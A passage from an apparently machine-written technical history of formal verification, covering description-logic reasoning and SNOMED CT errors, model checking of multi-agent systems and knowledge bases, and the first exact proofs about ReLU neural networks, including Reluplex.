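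Given the axiom that every person has a parent who is a person, a reasoner starting with Ann would, without a safeguard, invent a parent, a grandparent and so on forever. Reasoners avoid this by *blocking*. If a new individual has no requirements beyond those of an earlier one, the reasoner reuses the earlier individual's links. Here it adds Bo as Ann's parent, then reuses Ann's link, so Bo's parent is also Bo. This is biologically impossible, but no axiom forbids it, so the knowledge base is consistent.

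The method's guarantee has three parts, each with its own proof:

- **Soundness.** Every step preserves consistency: if the facts before the step are consistent, at least one of the resulting options is too. When every path ends in a clash, the starting point must therefore have been inconsistent. This makes "it follows" reliable.
- **Completeness.** When no more steps apply and some path has no clash, the individuals on that path form a real situation in which everything is true. This makes "it does not follow" and "consistent" reliable. An incomplete reasoner might report that the penguin knowledge base is consistent merely because it missed the clash.
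- **Termination.** The process always stops. For concepts without general axioms, each new individual has simpler requirements than the one before. With general axioms, the reasoner needs blocking and some rules about the order of steps.

Together, the three properties mean that the question is decidable and that the tableau method decides it. They are theorems about the algorithm, so a bug in a program that implements it can still produce a wrong answer.

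### Worst-case cost

A reasoner that is guaranteed to answer may still take a very long time. A description can require someone to have a son and a daughter, each of whom has a son and a daughter, and so on for n generations. The length of the description grows in proportion to n, but a straightforward tableau builds a family of 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 members, more than two million for 20 generations. A better algorithm examines one line of descent at a time and discards it before starting the next, so it needs little memory, though it may still be very slow. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka proved that subsumption between ALC concepts is *PSPACE-complete*, which means, roughly, that it can be decided with a modest amount of memory and is as hard as any other problem that can.

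General axioms make the problem harder. Consistency and subsumption in ALC with a TBox are *ExpTime-complete*, so every correct algorithm takes exponential time on some knowledge bases. OWL 2 includes everything in ALC, so its worst case is at least as bad.

Some researchers objected early on that worst-case analysis was a poor measure of a system's usual performance. Baader and colleagues acknowledge the objection but reply that the analysis showed designers which combinations of operators cause trouble, revealed conclusions that existing reasoners failed to draw, and provided difficult test cases for new reasoners.

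Another response was to choose a much smaller language. The logic EL has "and", "some" and a concept that contains everything, but no "not", "or" or "all". Its reasoners can classify a whole knowledge base in polynomial time, which makes EL attractive for medical terminologies with hundreds of thousands of axioms.

However, a consistency test is useless for EL, because every EL knowledge base is consistent. All its axioms of the form C ⊑ D and all its facts are true in a situation with a single individual that belongs to every concept and is related to itself by every role. EL cannot express that penguins do not fly, so no fact about a penguin can contradict the knowledge base. Errors in an EL knowledge base therefore appear only as wrong or missing conclusions.

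### When information is missing

Suppose a patient record lists Maria's asthma and no allergies. A database treats its contents as complete, so a search for patients without a penicillin allergy would return Maria. A description-logic reasoner makes the *open-world assumption* that a missing fact may be true or false. The record is consistent with Maria having the allergy and with her not having it, so the knowledge base entails neither, and the reasoner will not conclude that penicillin is safe for her. A doctor who has ruled out the allergy must add that as a fact.

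This caution is useful in medicine, but it also prevents the reasoner from detecting incomplete records. For example, if an axiom states that every patient has a blood group and Maria's record lists none, the tableau method adds an unnamed blood group for her and finds no inconsistency. A hospital needs a different kind of check to find incomplete records.

The open-world assumption also forces the reasoner to consider alternatives. Baader and colleagues illustrate this with the family of Oedipus. Iokaste is the mother of Oedipus and also of Polyneikes, whose father is Oedipus. Polyneikes has a son, Thersandros. The facts establish that Oedipus killed his father and that Thersandros did not, but leave open whether Polyneikes did. The reasoner must decide whether Iokaste has a child who killed his father and who has a child who did not. If Polyneikes killed his father, he is such a child,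 because his son Thersandros did not. If Polyneikes did not, Oedipus is such a child, because Polyneikes is his son. The answer is therefore yes, but a reasoner that looked for one particular son would miss it, because the facts do not determine which son it is.

CLASSIC and LOOM also accepted if-then rules similar to those of expert systems, but a rule applies only to individuals that the reasoner can prove meet its condition. Suppose one rule sends allergic patients to a specialist and another does the same for non-allergic patients. If these were axioms, they would entail that Maria sees a specialist, but as rules neither applies to her, because the reasoner can't prove either that she is allergic or that she isn't. However, the final set of facts does not depend on the order in which the system applies the rules, a property that the expert-system languages of the 1980s often lacked.

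### Justifications

A reasoner that reports an absurd conclusion is of limited help if the person who wrote the axioms has to search through thousands of them for the cause. A *justification* for a conclusion is a set of axioms that entails it, but would not if any one axiom were removed. In the penguin example, the fact about Tux and the three axioms form the only justification for the inconsistency, so removing any of the four restores consistency.

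The best-known case is SNOMED CT, a terminology for clinical records. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries use SNOMED CT and that it contains over 378,000 concepts. SNOMED International publishes the logical definitions of these concepts as OWL axioms, as described in its *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification*. A description-logic reasoner derives the hierarchy from the definitions.

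At one time, the definitions entailed that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, traced this to six of the 379,704 axioms in the 2005 release. They explained the mistake with a simplified version, in which the justification has four axioms:

- An amputation of a finger is an amputation located in a finger structure.
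- An amputation of a hand is an amputation located in a hand structure.
- Every finger structure is a part of the hand.
- Every part of the hand is a hand structure.

"Hand structure" covers the whole hand and all its parts. This works for injuries, since an injury to a finger is an injury to the hand. It fails for amputations, which should refer to the entire hand or the entire finger, because it implies that amputating a finger is amputating the hand. The justification narrows the search to a few axioms, but a person still has to decide which of them is wrong. Deleting the axiom that fingers are parts of the hand would remove the false conclusion, but also many true ones.

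The obvious way to find a justification is to remove one axiom at a time and test whether the conclusion still follows. For SNOMED CT this takes 379,704 tests, and Baader and Suntisrivaraporn's run had not finished after 24 hours. A binary search, which tries to discard half the axioms at once, took 26 minutes.

Their faster method first extracts the part of the knowledge base that could matter. It starts with the concept "amputation of finger" and adds any axiom whose left-hand side uses only names it has already reached. It then adds the names on the right-hand sides of those axioms and repeats. No justification can contain an axiom that this search fails to reach, because interpreting every unreached concept and role as empty makes such an axiom true without affecting the others. For the finger example, the search selected 57 axioms, and the reasoner found the justification in about half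 a second.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn also computed justifications for a large sample of SNOMED CT's conclusions, and 78% of them had ten axioms or fewer, which is short enough for a person to read. But about a third of the sampled conclusions about medical procedures had more than one justification. To remove a false conclusion, an editor must change at least one axiom in every justification. In the worst case, the number of justifications grows exponentially with the number of axioms.

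### Errors in a medical terminology

Justifications help only after someone has noticed a wrong conclusion, and they cannot explain why a conclusion is missing. Hospitals and researchers rely on SNOMED CT's hierarchy to find patients, so that a search for a disease also returns everyone with one of its subtypes. The search can therefore miss patients who have the disease if the hierarchy lacks a link, or return patients who do not have it if a link is wrong.

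Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype*, measured the effect of such errors. They collected 407 missing links and 48 wrong ones from earlier audits, all confirmed by domain experts and still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. They then searched the records of about seven million American patients.

One missing link should have classified osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of arthritis of the knee. Without it, a search for arthritis of the knee returned 47,552 patients instead of 660,907, or about 7% of the correct number. A wrong link classified every "finding of thought content" as a "disturbance in content of thought", so a search for the disturbance returned 212,681 patients instead of 8. Other errors made almost no difference. For example, a missing link for one type of breast cancer left out 34 of 60,272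 patients.

All of this can happen when the reasoner works correctly. The knee link was missing because the definitions did not entail it, and in a language without "not", its absence could not produce a contradiction either. The auditors found most of their candidates by comparing concept names, for example by looking for shared words, and then asked physicians or terminology specialists to judge them.

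The 407 and 48 are not estimates of the total number of errors. In one of the earlier audits, an automated method suggested 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. At that rate, about 2,900 of the suggested links would be truly missing, although editors have since corrected some. *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies* gives a more direct estimate for SNOMED CT's small branch of medical specimen concepts. An expert reviewed 100 randomly chosen concepts from the 2018 release and found modelling problems in 14.

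Even experts do not always agree on what is wrong. Lee and colleagues examined 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition and found possible problems in 38, many of which were incomplete or inconsistent names. When the three researchers independently classified ten of the problems, they initially agreed on only six.

SNOMED International publishes a new edition every month, and a reasoner can classify each one from scratch. But when a system changes its own facts as it acts, a consistent state may lead to an inconsistent one, so a check has to cover whole sequences of states.

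## 1991 to today: model checking of systems that act on knowledge

Model checking tests whether a property holds on every possible run of a system. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented it independently in the early 1980s. Until then, people usually had to prove programs correct by hand. This worked for small programs but was too hard for large ones, according to *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009). A *model checker* replaces the manual proof with an automatic search. Researchers later used the same kind of search for programs that act on what they know or believe, and for knowledge bases whose facts change.

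### States, runs and formulas about time

A *transition system* consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, and transitions that determine which states can follow which. A *run* is a path through the states from a starting state.

One example is a controller for a valve on a tank. A sensor reads high or low and the valve is open or closed, so there are four states. At each step, the controller sets the valve to be open at the next step if the current reading is low and closed if it is high. The reading can change at any step. The system starts with a high reading and a closed valve.

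*Temporal logic* adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three of them are enough here:

| Formula | True if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AG p | p is always true, on every run | AG ¬(high ∧ open): the valve is never open while the sensor reads high |
| AF p | p is true at some point on every run | AF open: the valve is certain to open eventually |
| EF p | p is true at some point on at least one run | EF open: the valve can open |

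The first example is a safety property, like the limit on drug doses in an expert system. The second is a *liveness* property, which requires that something good eventually happens.

To check the safety property, the model checker explores the states that the system can reach. From the start, the reading can drop to low while the valve is still closed. The controller then opens the valve, but by the next step the reading may be high again. The checker returns this run as a counterexample:

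high, closed → low, closed → high, open

The controller acted on a reading that was one step old. Suppose the designer adds a mechanical interlock that shuts the valve whenever the reading is high. The search now finds only three reachable states, none with both a high reading and an open valve. No run can leave these three states, so this proves the property for runs of any length.

The liveness property is still false because the reading might stay high forever. The checker returns a run that repeats the starting state endlessly. If the designer assumes that two low readings in a row will eventually occur, the valve is certain to open. Liveness properties are needed because a valve that never opens would also satisfy the safety property.

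Model checking is sound and complete for finite transition systems. For formulas like these, its running time is proportional to the size of the system times the length of the formula. Clarke called the counterexamples it produces invaluable for debugging and noted that some people use model checkers only to get them.

The proof about the valve concerns the sensor's reading, not the pressure in the tank, and assumes that the interlock works instantly. Sifakis judged that faithful models of hardware were fairly easy to generate, which helps explain the method's early success there. Software was harder because somebody first had to define exactly what programs in a language such as C mean. In 2009, nobody knew how to model hardware and software together in the same detail.

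### State explosion

The number of states grows as quickly as the number of input combinations in an expert system. A system with n yes-or-no variables can have up to 2ⁿ states, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Parallel processes also multiply the number of states, so ten processes with ten states each have ten billion combinations. Emerson estimated that storing every state separately is adequate for systems with about a million states.

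In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student, realised that a checker could store a description of a set of states instead of listing its members, an approach called *symbolic model checking*. In a system with 100 true-or-false variables, the condition "the valve is closed" describes 2⁹⁹ states. The checker stores each set as a *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no questions. It computes all the successors of a set in one operation, and repeats this until the set stops growing. According to Clarke and colleagues, the method soon handled systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised this to more than 10¹²⁰.

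Symbolic checking keeps the full guarantee, but it depends on the sets of states having compact descriptions, and some do not. For a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, the diagram for the middle bit of the result grows exponentially with n, no matter how the input bits are ordered.

*Bounded model checking* guarantees less, because it checks only runs of a chosen length k. The checker writes a propositional formula that has a solution exactly when some run of k steps violates the specification, then passes it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for such solutions. For the valve without the interlock, the formula has no solution for k = 1, and the solution for k = 2 is the counterexample above. Clarke describes a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells and 9,499 inputs. Its shortest failing run had 37 steps, and the program found it in 69 seconds.

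If the solver finds no failing run, the property may be true, or the shortest failing run may be longer than k. An engineer who stopped at k = 1 would have missed the fault in the valve. The result becomes a proof if k is large enough to cover the shortest route between any two states, however far apart, but the k this requires is usually hard to compute. There are other ways to complete the proof, but Clarke still described the problem as open research.

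Another response to state explosion is *abstraction*, which merges similar states. Suppose a controller opens the valve only after ten low readings in a row, and the simplified model records only whether the count has reached ten. The simplified model allows every run of the real system, so a proof that something never happens in the model also holds for the system. But the model also allows the count to jump from one to ten, so the checker may report that the valve can open after a single low reading. The checker then replays this run on the detailed model, where it is impossible, and refines the simplified model.

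### Halpern and Vardi's argument

Many requirements are about what somebody knows. A secret is safe if no outsider ever learns it, and two trains can share a tunnel safely if neither driver enters without knowing that the other train is outside.

AI researchers usually represented an agent's knowledge as a set of formulas, called a knowledge base. The agent knew a fact if a program could derive it from those formulas. To reason about knowledge itself, the program also needed axioms such as "whatever an agent knows is true". Such derivations can be laborious. *Reasoning about Knowledge*, the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, uses six steps to prove that an agent who knows "p and q" knows p.

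In *Model Checking vs. Theorem Proving* (1991), Halpern and Vardi proposed representing an agent's knowledge as a model instead of as a set of axioms. The model contains the possible states and records which of them the agent cannot tell apart. A program then checks whether a formula is true in that model. This is often much easier than deciding whether the formula follows from axioms, which requires it to be true in every model of those axioms.

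A model also determines what an agent does not know. If a knowledge base contains only the fact that a safe has a four-digit code, it doesn't follow that a burglar does not know the code, since the burglar might have another source of information. An axiom would have to be added to exclude that. In a model where the burglar cannot tell apart the states with different codes, the burglar does not know the code, and no further axioms are needed.

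Model checking requires somebody to build a model, and the result applies only to that model, whereas a derivation from axioms covers every system that obeys them. Halpern (1999), in *Set-Theoretic Completeness for Epistemic and Conditional Logic*, notes that model checking typically works with one fixed model, which the program under test generates. This limitation matters little when verifying a particular program. It is more serious when the model has to describe what a person or robot knows about the outside world, because no program generates that model.

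The proposal took time to catch on. According to Lomuscio and Penczek's *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2015), the first work on model checking multi-agent systems for properties of knowledge and time came in 1999, when van der Meyden and Shilov studied how hard the problem is.

### Evaluating a formula about knowledge

Each agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information available to it. An agent cannot tell two states of the whole system apart if its local state is the same in both. The formula K₁p, "agent 1 knows p", is true in a state if p is true in every reachable state that agent 1 cannot tell apart from it.

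Lomuscio and Penczek give the example of two trains on separate tracks that share a tunnel with room for only one. Each train is away, waiting or in the tunnel, and a signal is green when the tunnel is free and red when it is not. A train's local state is its own position. The system has eight reachable states:

| Train 1 | Train 2 may be | Does train 1 know whether train 2 is in the tunnel? |
|---|---|---|
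| in the tunnel | away or waiting | yes |
| waiting | away, waiting or in the tunnel | no |
| away | away, waiting or in the tunnel | no |

One specification is AG(train 1 in tunnel → K₁ ¬(train 2 in tunnel)). Train 1 is in the tunnel in two reachable states. It cannot tell them apart because they differ only in whether train 2 is away or waiting. Train 2 is outside the tunnel in both, so train 1 knows this and the specification is true. If a faulty train could pass a red signal, both trains would be in the tunnel in a third such state, and the specification would be false.

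Another specification is that whenever train 1 is outside the tunnel, it does not know whether train 2 is inside. The last two rows of the table show that this is true with these local states. It would be false if a waiting train's local state included the colour of the signal, because the train would then know on green that the tunnel was free. Lomuscio and Penczek's English version of this formula leaves out a "not", so it describes a train inside the tunnel and is false. Model checking would not reveal this error, because it applies only to the formula.

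Knowledge formulas can also express secrecy. In one puzzle, three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the agency paid, but if one of them paid, the others should not learn who. Each pair flips a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. If the number of "different" announcements is odd, one of the cryptographers paid.

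Suppose Ann did not pay and sees two heads. Bob announces "different" and Carl announces "same". If the coin that Bob and Carl share shows heads, Bob lied and is the payer. If it shows tails, Carl lied and is the payer. Ann cannot tell these two states apart, so she knows that a colleague paid but not which one. Lomuscio and Penczek write this requirement as a formula, which is true in their model of the protocol.

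The knowledge operator does not represent probability. If the hidden coin landed heads 99% of the time, the formula would still be true, although Ann could be almost certain that Bob had paid. The operator does not represent computational effort either, so an agent counts as knowing everything that its local state determines, even if working it out would take centuries.

### Model checkers for multi-agent systems

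*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes an open-source model checker for systems of several agents. The user lists each agent's local states and actions, the actions allowed in each local state, and how the local state changes. The checker combines these into one transition system and stores it in binary decision diagrams. To find the states in which an agent knows p, the checker collects the states in which p is false, adds every state that the agent cannot tell apart from one of them, and takes the remaining reachable states.

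MCMAS can also check whether a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees a result whatever the others do. Some strategies depend on information the agents lack. For example, a robot may face two doors that look identical to it, one leading to an exit and the other to a pit. There is a strategy that picks the correct door in each state, but the robot can't tell which state it is in, so it could follow the strategy only by guessing. MCMAS can therefore restrict the check to *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same action in all states that look the same to the agent. With this restriction, the robot has no strategy that guarantees reaching the exit.

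In MCMAS, an agent remembers only what its local state contains. If agents with incomplete information could remember their whole past, it would be undecidable whether a group has a winning strategy. The ordinary version of MCMAS also needs a fixed list of agents, so a proof for three trains does not cover four. SAIL, a research group at Imperial College London, offers experimental versions for an unlimited number of agents and for open systems, which agents can join or leave, on its page *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*.

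### Agent programs

Engineers often divide an autonomous machine into a control system, which makes continuous adjustments, and a separate program that makes the larger decisions. If a satellite's fuel line bursts, for example, the decision program might switch to another line. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for verifying decision programs that have explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and applies it to a search-and-rescue scenario, satellites and a car's adaptive cruise control.

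Proving that nothing bad ever happens to a satellite requires a model of the satellite's surroundings. Dennis and colleagues replaced this specification with a narrower one, that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Their method has three main steps:

1. Engineers work out from the program which perceptions can reach the agent.
2. The model checker explores how the agent behaves under every combination of these perceptions. Where possible, it explores the runs of the actual program, which is slower than checking a separate model but avoids mistakes in writing one.
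3. If engineers have reliable assumptions about the surroundings, they add them as logical statements and derive further conclusions.

The result of the second step holds whatever the sensors report, but it concerns only the agent's decisions. For example, a proof may show that an agent never opens a valve while it believes the pressure is high. If the pressure sensor sticks at "low", the proof is still correct, but the agent may open the valve at high pressure and cause an accident.

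Dennis and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that a proof about the real world also needs assumptions about the world, which tend to be hidden from users in a complicated model. Their method keeps the assumptions visible. They add that the decision program often replaces a human operator, so it is natural to ask whether it would make the same choice as a person with the same information. This is a good reason to verify decisions separately, but the safety of the whole machine still depends on the assumptions in the third step, which someone has to test by other means. The method also needs a program with explicit beliefs, which a neural controller does not have.

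### Knowledge bases that change

*Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2014) combined model checking with description logic. A *knowledge and action base* has a fixed TBox of general axioms and an ABox of facts that actions can change. Each action has effects of the form "if the knowledge base entails this, the next ABox contains that", and further rules determine when each action is allowed. The definition excludes any action whose result would contradict the TBox, so every state the system reaches is consistent if the first one is. Verification can then check other properties, such as whether a customer who has paid will eventually receive the goods.

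Their running example is a world of comic-book characters. At first, the Joker lives in "city1" and Batman lives in Gotham, and an axiom allows each character only one city. When the Joker challenges Batman, the action keeps all the old facts and adds that the Joker lives in Gotham. Two names can refer to the same thing, as in OWL, so the reasoner finds no contradiction and concludes that city1 is Gotham. That is correct if "city1" stood for an unknown address, but wrong if the Joker has moved. To represent a move, the action would have to drop the old address.

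Actions can also introduce new individuals, such as a customer or an invoice. If an action creates a new individual each time it is performed, the system can run forever without returning to an earlier state. The number of states may therefore be infinite, and an ordinary model checker may never finish.

Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve the problem in general. They showed how to make a knowledge and action base imitate any *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape is an individual, and facts record its symbol, its neighbours and the position of the machine's head. Each instruction has a corresponding action, which creates a new cell if the head moves past the last one. The fact Stop appears when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always decide EF Stop would therefore decide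 whether any program halts, which is impossible. The construction uses an empty TBox, no negation, and no restrictions on when actions may run, so the difficulty comes from the unlimited supply of new individuals, not from the description logic.

### Bounds that restore decidability

Limiting the number of individuals makes verification possible again. A system is *run-bounded* if, for some number b, fewer than b different individuals appear in any entire run. *Verification of Inconsistency-Aware Knowledge and Action Bases (Extended Version)* (2013) shows how to build a finite transition system with the same temporal properties as a run-bounded system, so an ordinary model checker can check those properties.

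It may be hard to tell from the actions whether every run stays within a bound, so Bagheri Hariri and colleagues used a stricter condition, *weak acyclicity*, which a program can test by drawing a graph. If an action creates an invoice for each order, the program draws a special arrow from "order" to "invoice". An action that only copies an individual from one concept to another gets an ordinary arrow. If no loop contains a special arrow, new individuals cannot go on producing others indefinitely. The system would fail the test if another action created a replacement order for each invoice, because the two special arrows would form a loop.

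Verification of weakly acyclic systems is decidable in exponential time. *Adding Context to Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) extends the result to systems whose axioms depend on a changing context. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues argue that weak acyclicity is not too severe a restriction, because business processes rarely need unlimited chains of new data. They acknowledge that some systems would need redesigning to satisfy it, and that nobody has a systematic way to do this.

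A run bound is still awkward for a system that operates for years. Suppose a help desk never has more than 50 open tickets and deletes each one when it is closed. Over time it handles an unlimited number of tickets, so it is not run-bounded, but it is *state-bounded* because the number of individuals in any one state is limited. This weaker condition can be enough, since a checker can reuse the names of deleted tickets for new ones. *Verification of Data-aware Business Processes in the Presence of Ontologies* (2016) notes that such results also assume *uniformity*, which means roughly that the system does not treat individuals differently just because of their names.

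*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) proves a similar result for the situation calculus, an older logic for describing actions. If the number of facts in every situation stays within a bound, verification is decidable, though it takes exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm can check whether a system that starts within the bound stays within it. If it doesn't, designers can block every action that would exceed the bound. This makes the proof possible but changes the system, since the help desk would have to turn away the customer with the 51st ticket.

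A proof about a neural network must also cover infinitely many cases, because the network's inputs can vary continuously. The first such proofs required different methods.

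## 2010 to 2017: the first proofs about neural networks

A *feedforward* neural network passes numbers through layers of units in one direction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an *activation function*. The last layer produces the outputs, such as a score for each possible label. The early exact proofs concern networks built from *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs. ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

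Such a network N has no changing state, so its specification needs no operators for time. The specification usually has the form "for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y". For example, X might contain all slightly altered versions of one photograph, and Y all outputs in which "cat" has the highest score. A counterexample is a single input in X whose output lies outside Y.

The following sections use a very small network with one input x. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output y is their sum. At least one of the two is always 0, so y is the absolute value of x.

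### A robot arm and three hidden units

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella described what they believed to be the first formal verification of a neural network. With few exceptions, engineers at the time used neural networks only in systems with the lowest safety requirements, because they had no effective way to rule out misbehaviour.

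Their network predicted the position of an industrial robot's hand along one axis from the angles of its six joints. It had three hidden units and was trained on 141 simulated positions, all within 0.35 metres of the centre. Its estimated error was about 2.4 centimetres, normally considered very good. The specification required the prediction to stay within chosen limits for every allowed combination of angles.

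The hidden units used the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of ReLU. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NeVer, covered the curve with boxes and calculated with ranges instead of single numbers. The curve's slope is never more than 1/4, so it rises by at most p/4 over a step of width p, and this determines how tall the boxes must be. The boxed version is an abstraction like those in model checking, so a proof about it also holds for the real network. When the solver found a counterexample that applied only to the boxed version, NeVer narrowed the boxes and started again.

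NeVer proved that the prediction always stays within 0.575 metres of the centre. It also found an input for which the prediction was more than 0.55 metres away, although no training example was more than 0.35 metres away. The proof took about six seconds. For an easier limit of 0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5 and about 27 hours with more precise boxes of width 0.005.

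Pulina and Tacchella then took an input that broke the limit only in the boxed version, added it to the training data with the correct position from the simulator, and trained a new network. They proved a limit of 0.4 metres for this network, and 0.355 metres after a second round. Retraining sometimes made the provable limits worse, so every new network needed a new proof.

The specification did not require accurate predictions. For one input, the original network predicted 0.484 metres when the correct answer was 0.17, which is a large error for a robot arm but within the proved limit.

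### Adversarial examples

Three years later, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported a weakness in image classifiers. They took an image x that a network N classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that would produce a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to N(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) used an approximate search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, because the exact minimum is hard to compute. For every network studied and every image tried, the search found a change that caused an error but that people could hardly see. The paper called the altered images *adversarial examples*. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich", with an average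 distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It made no errors on its training images when they added random noise of size 0.1, but it misclassified all of them after carefully chosen changes with an average size of 0.058. Random testing would probably have missed this weakness. Some of the altered images also fooled networks trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

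*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score is the sum of 1,000 pixels, each multiplied by 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 10 to it, although no pixel changes visibly. This explanation also led to a fast way of generating adversarial examples.

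The discovery of adversarial examples made local robustness the standard property to prove. The 2026 paper *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reports that such examples exist for most convolutional networks. Researchers have published many attacks and defences, but an attack that finds no adversarial example does not show that none exists.

### Deciding the question case by case

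A ReLU is *on* if the number it receives is positive, in which case it outputs that number unchanged, and *off* if the number is negative, in which case it outputs 0 (at exactly 0, both descriptions fit). Once a verifier fixes the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the conditions for those states are linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly determine whether any input satisfies the inequalities and breaks the specification.

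We can prove that the absolute-value network meets the specification that y is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1 by checking the four on/off combinations of its two units. When only the first unit is on, x is between 0 and 1 and y = x. When only the second is on, x is between −1 and 0 and y = −x. The other two combinations are possible only at x = 0, where y = 0. So y is at most 1 in all four cases.

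The same procedure works for any ReLU network and any specification made of linear inequalities, so the question is decidable. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of states, so listing them all is infeasible for a network with 300 units.

### Why no shortcut works for every network

A better method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. As with subsumption in the description language FL, a method that was always fast would also give fast solutions to a large family of other problems, which probably have none.

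The proof turns one of these puzzles, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the puzzle is to make every clause true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only if x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. A single unit can detect the failure:

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

The result is 1 for the failing combination. For the other seven, x₂ − x₁ − x₃ is 0 or less, so the result is 0. With one such unit for each clause, their outputs add up to the number of clauses that fail.

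This is not yet enough, because a network also accepts fractions. If every input is ½, every clause unit gives 0, even if the formula has no solution. The network therefore also adds the following term for each input x:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This equals x when x is between 0 and ½, and 1 − x when x is between ½ and 1, so on the range from 0 to 1 it is zero only at 0 and 1. None of the terms in the total can be negative, so the total is zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. The specification "the output is positive for every input between 0 and 1" is therefore true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

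Katz, Barrett and colleagues published an earlier version of this argument in *Reluplex* (2017), but it contained a mistake. They added units meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, but these units accept every value in between. Sälzer and Lange found the mistake and gave a correct proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), on which the version above is based. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, regardless of the number of inputs.

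The encoding is also used to test whether verifiers are correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the organisers' test set of 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with known answers.

### How Reluplex works

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Before 2017, exact tools could handle only networks with about 20 hidden units. Other methods simplified the problem, for example by considering a region so small that no unit could change state within it. Katz and colleagues wanted to verify larger regions without listing every combination of unit states.

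Their program, Reluplex, extends the *simplex method*, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with a trial value for every variable, finds a value outside its allowed range, and corrects that value by adjusting other variables. It repeats this until every value is within its range or it can show that no solution exists.

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the number before the function and f for the number after it. At first it allows them to disagree. It looks for a counterexample in four steps:

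1. It repairs any value outside its allowed range, as simplex does.
2. If f differs from ReLU(b) for some unit, it changes one of the two to match. This may push other values out of range, so it returns to step 1.
3. If it has repaired the same unit several times (five, in the experiments), it *splits* the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off.
4. If it finds values that satisfy every constraint, they form a counterexample. If every case turns out to be impossible, the specification is proved.

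Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the absolute-value network. (They describe its output as always equal to its input, but their equations give this only for inputs of 0 or more.) Suppose the specification is that the output stays below 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1. A counterexample needs y to be at least 0.5, and the search goes as follows:

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
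|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y, and f₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ should equal x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ should equal −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The input 0.5 is a counterexample, and Reluplex found it without splitting.

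Proofs often need splits, but one split can determine whether many other units are on or off. Suppose Reluplex has to show that y cannot reach 1.1 for inputs from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit can output up to 1, so the ranges alone show only that y is at most 2. If Reluplex splits on the first unit, the "on" case requires x to be at least 0. The second unit is then off, so y equals x and cannot exceed 1. The "off" case is symmetric. In the aircraft networks described below, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units fixed the state of all the others.

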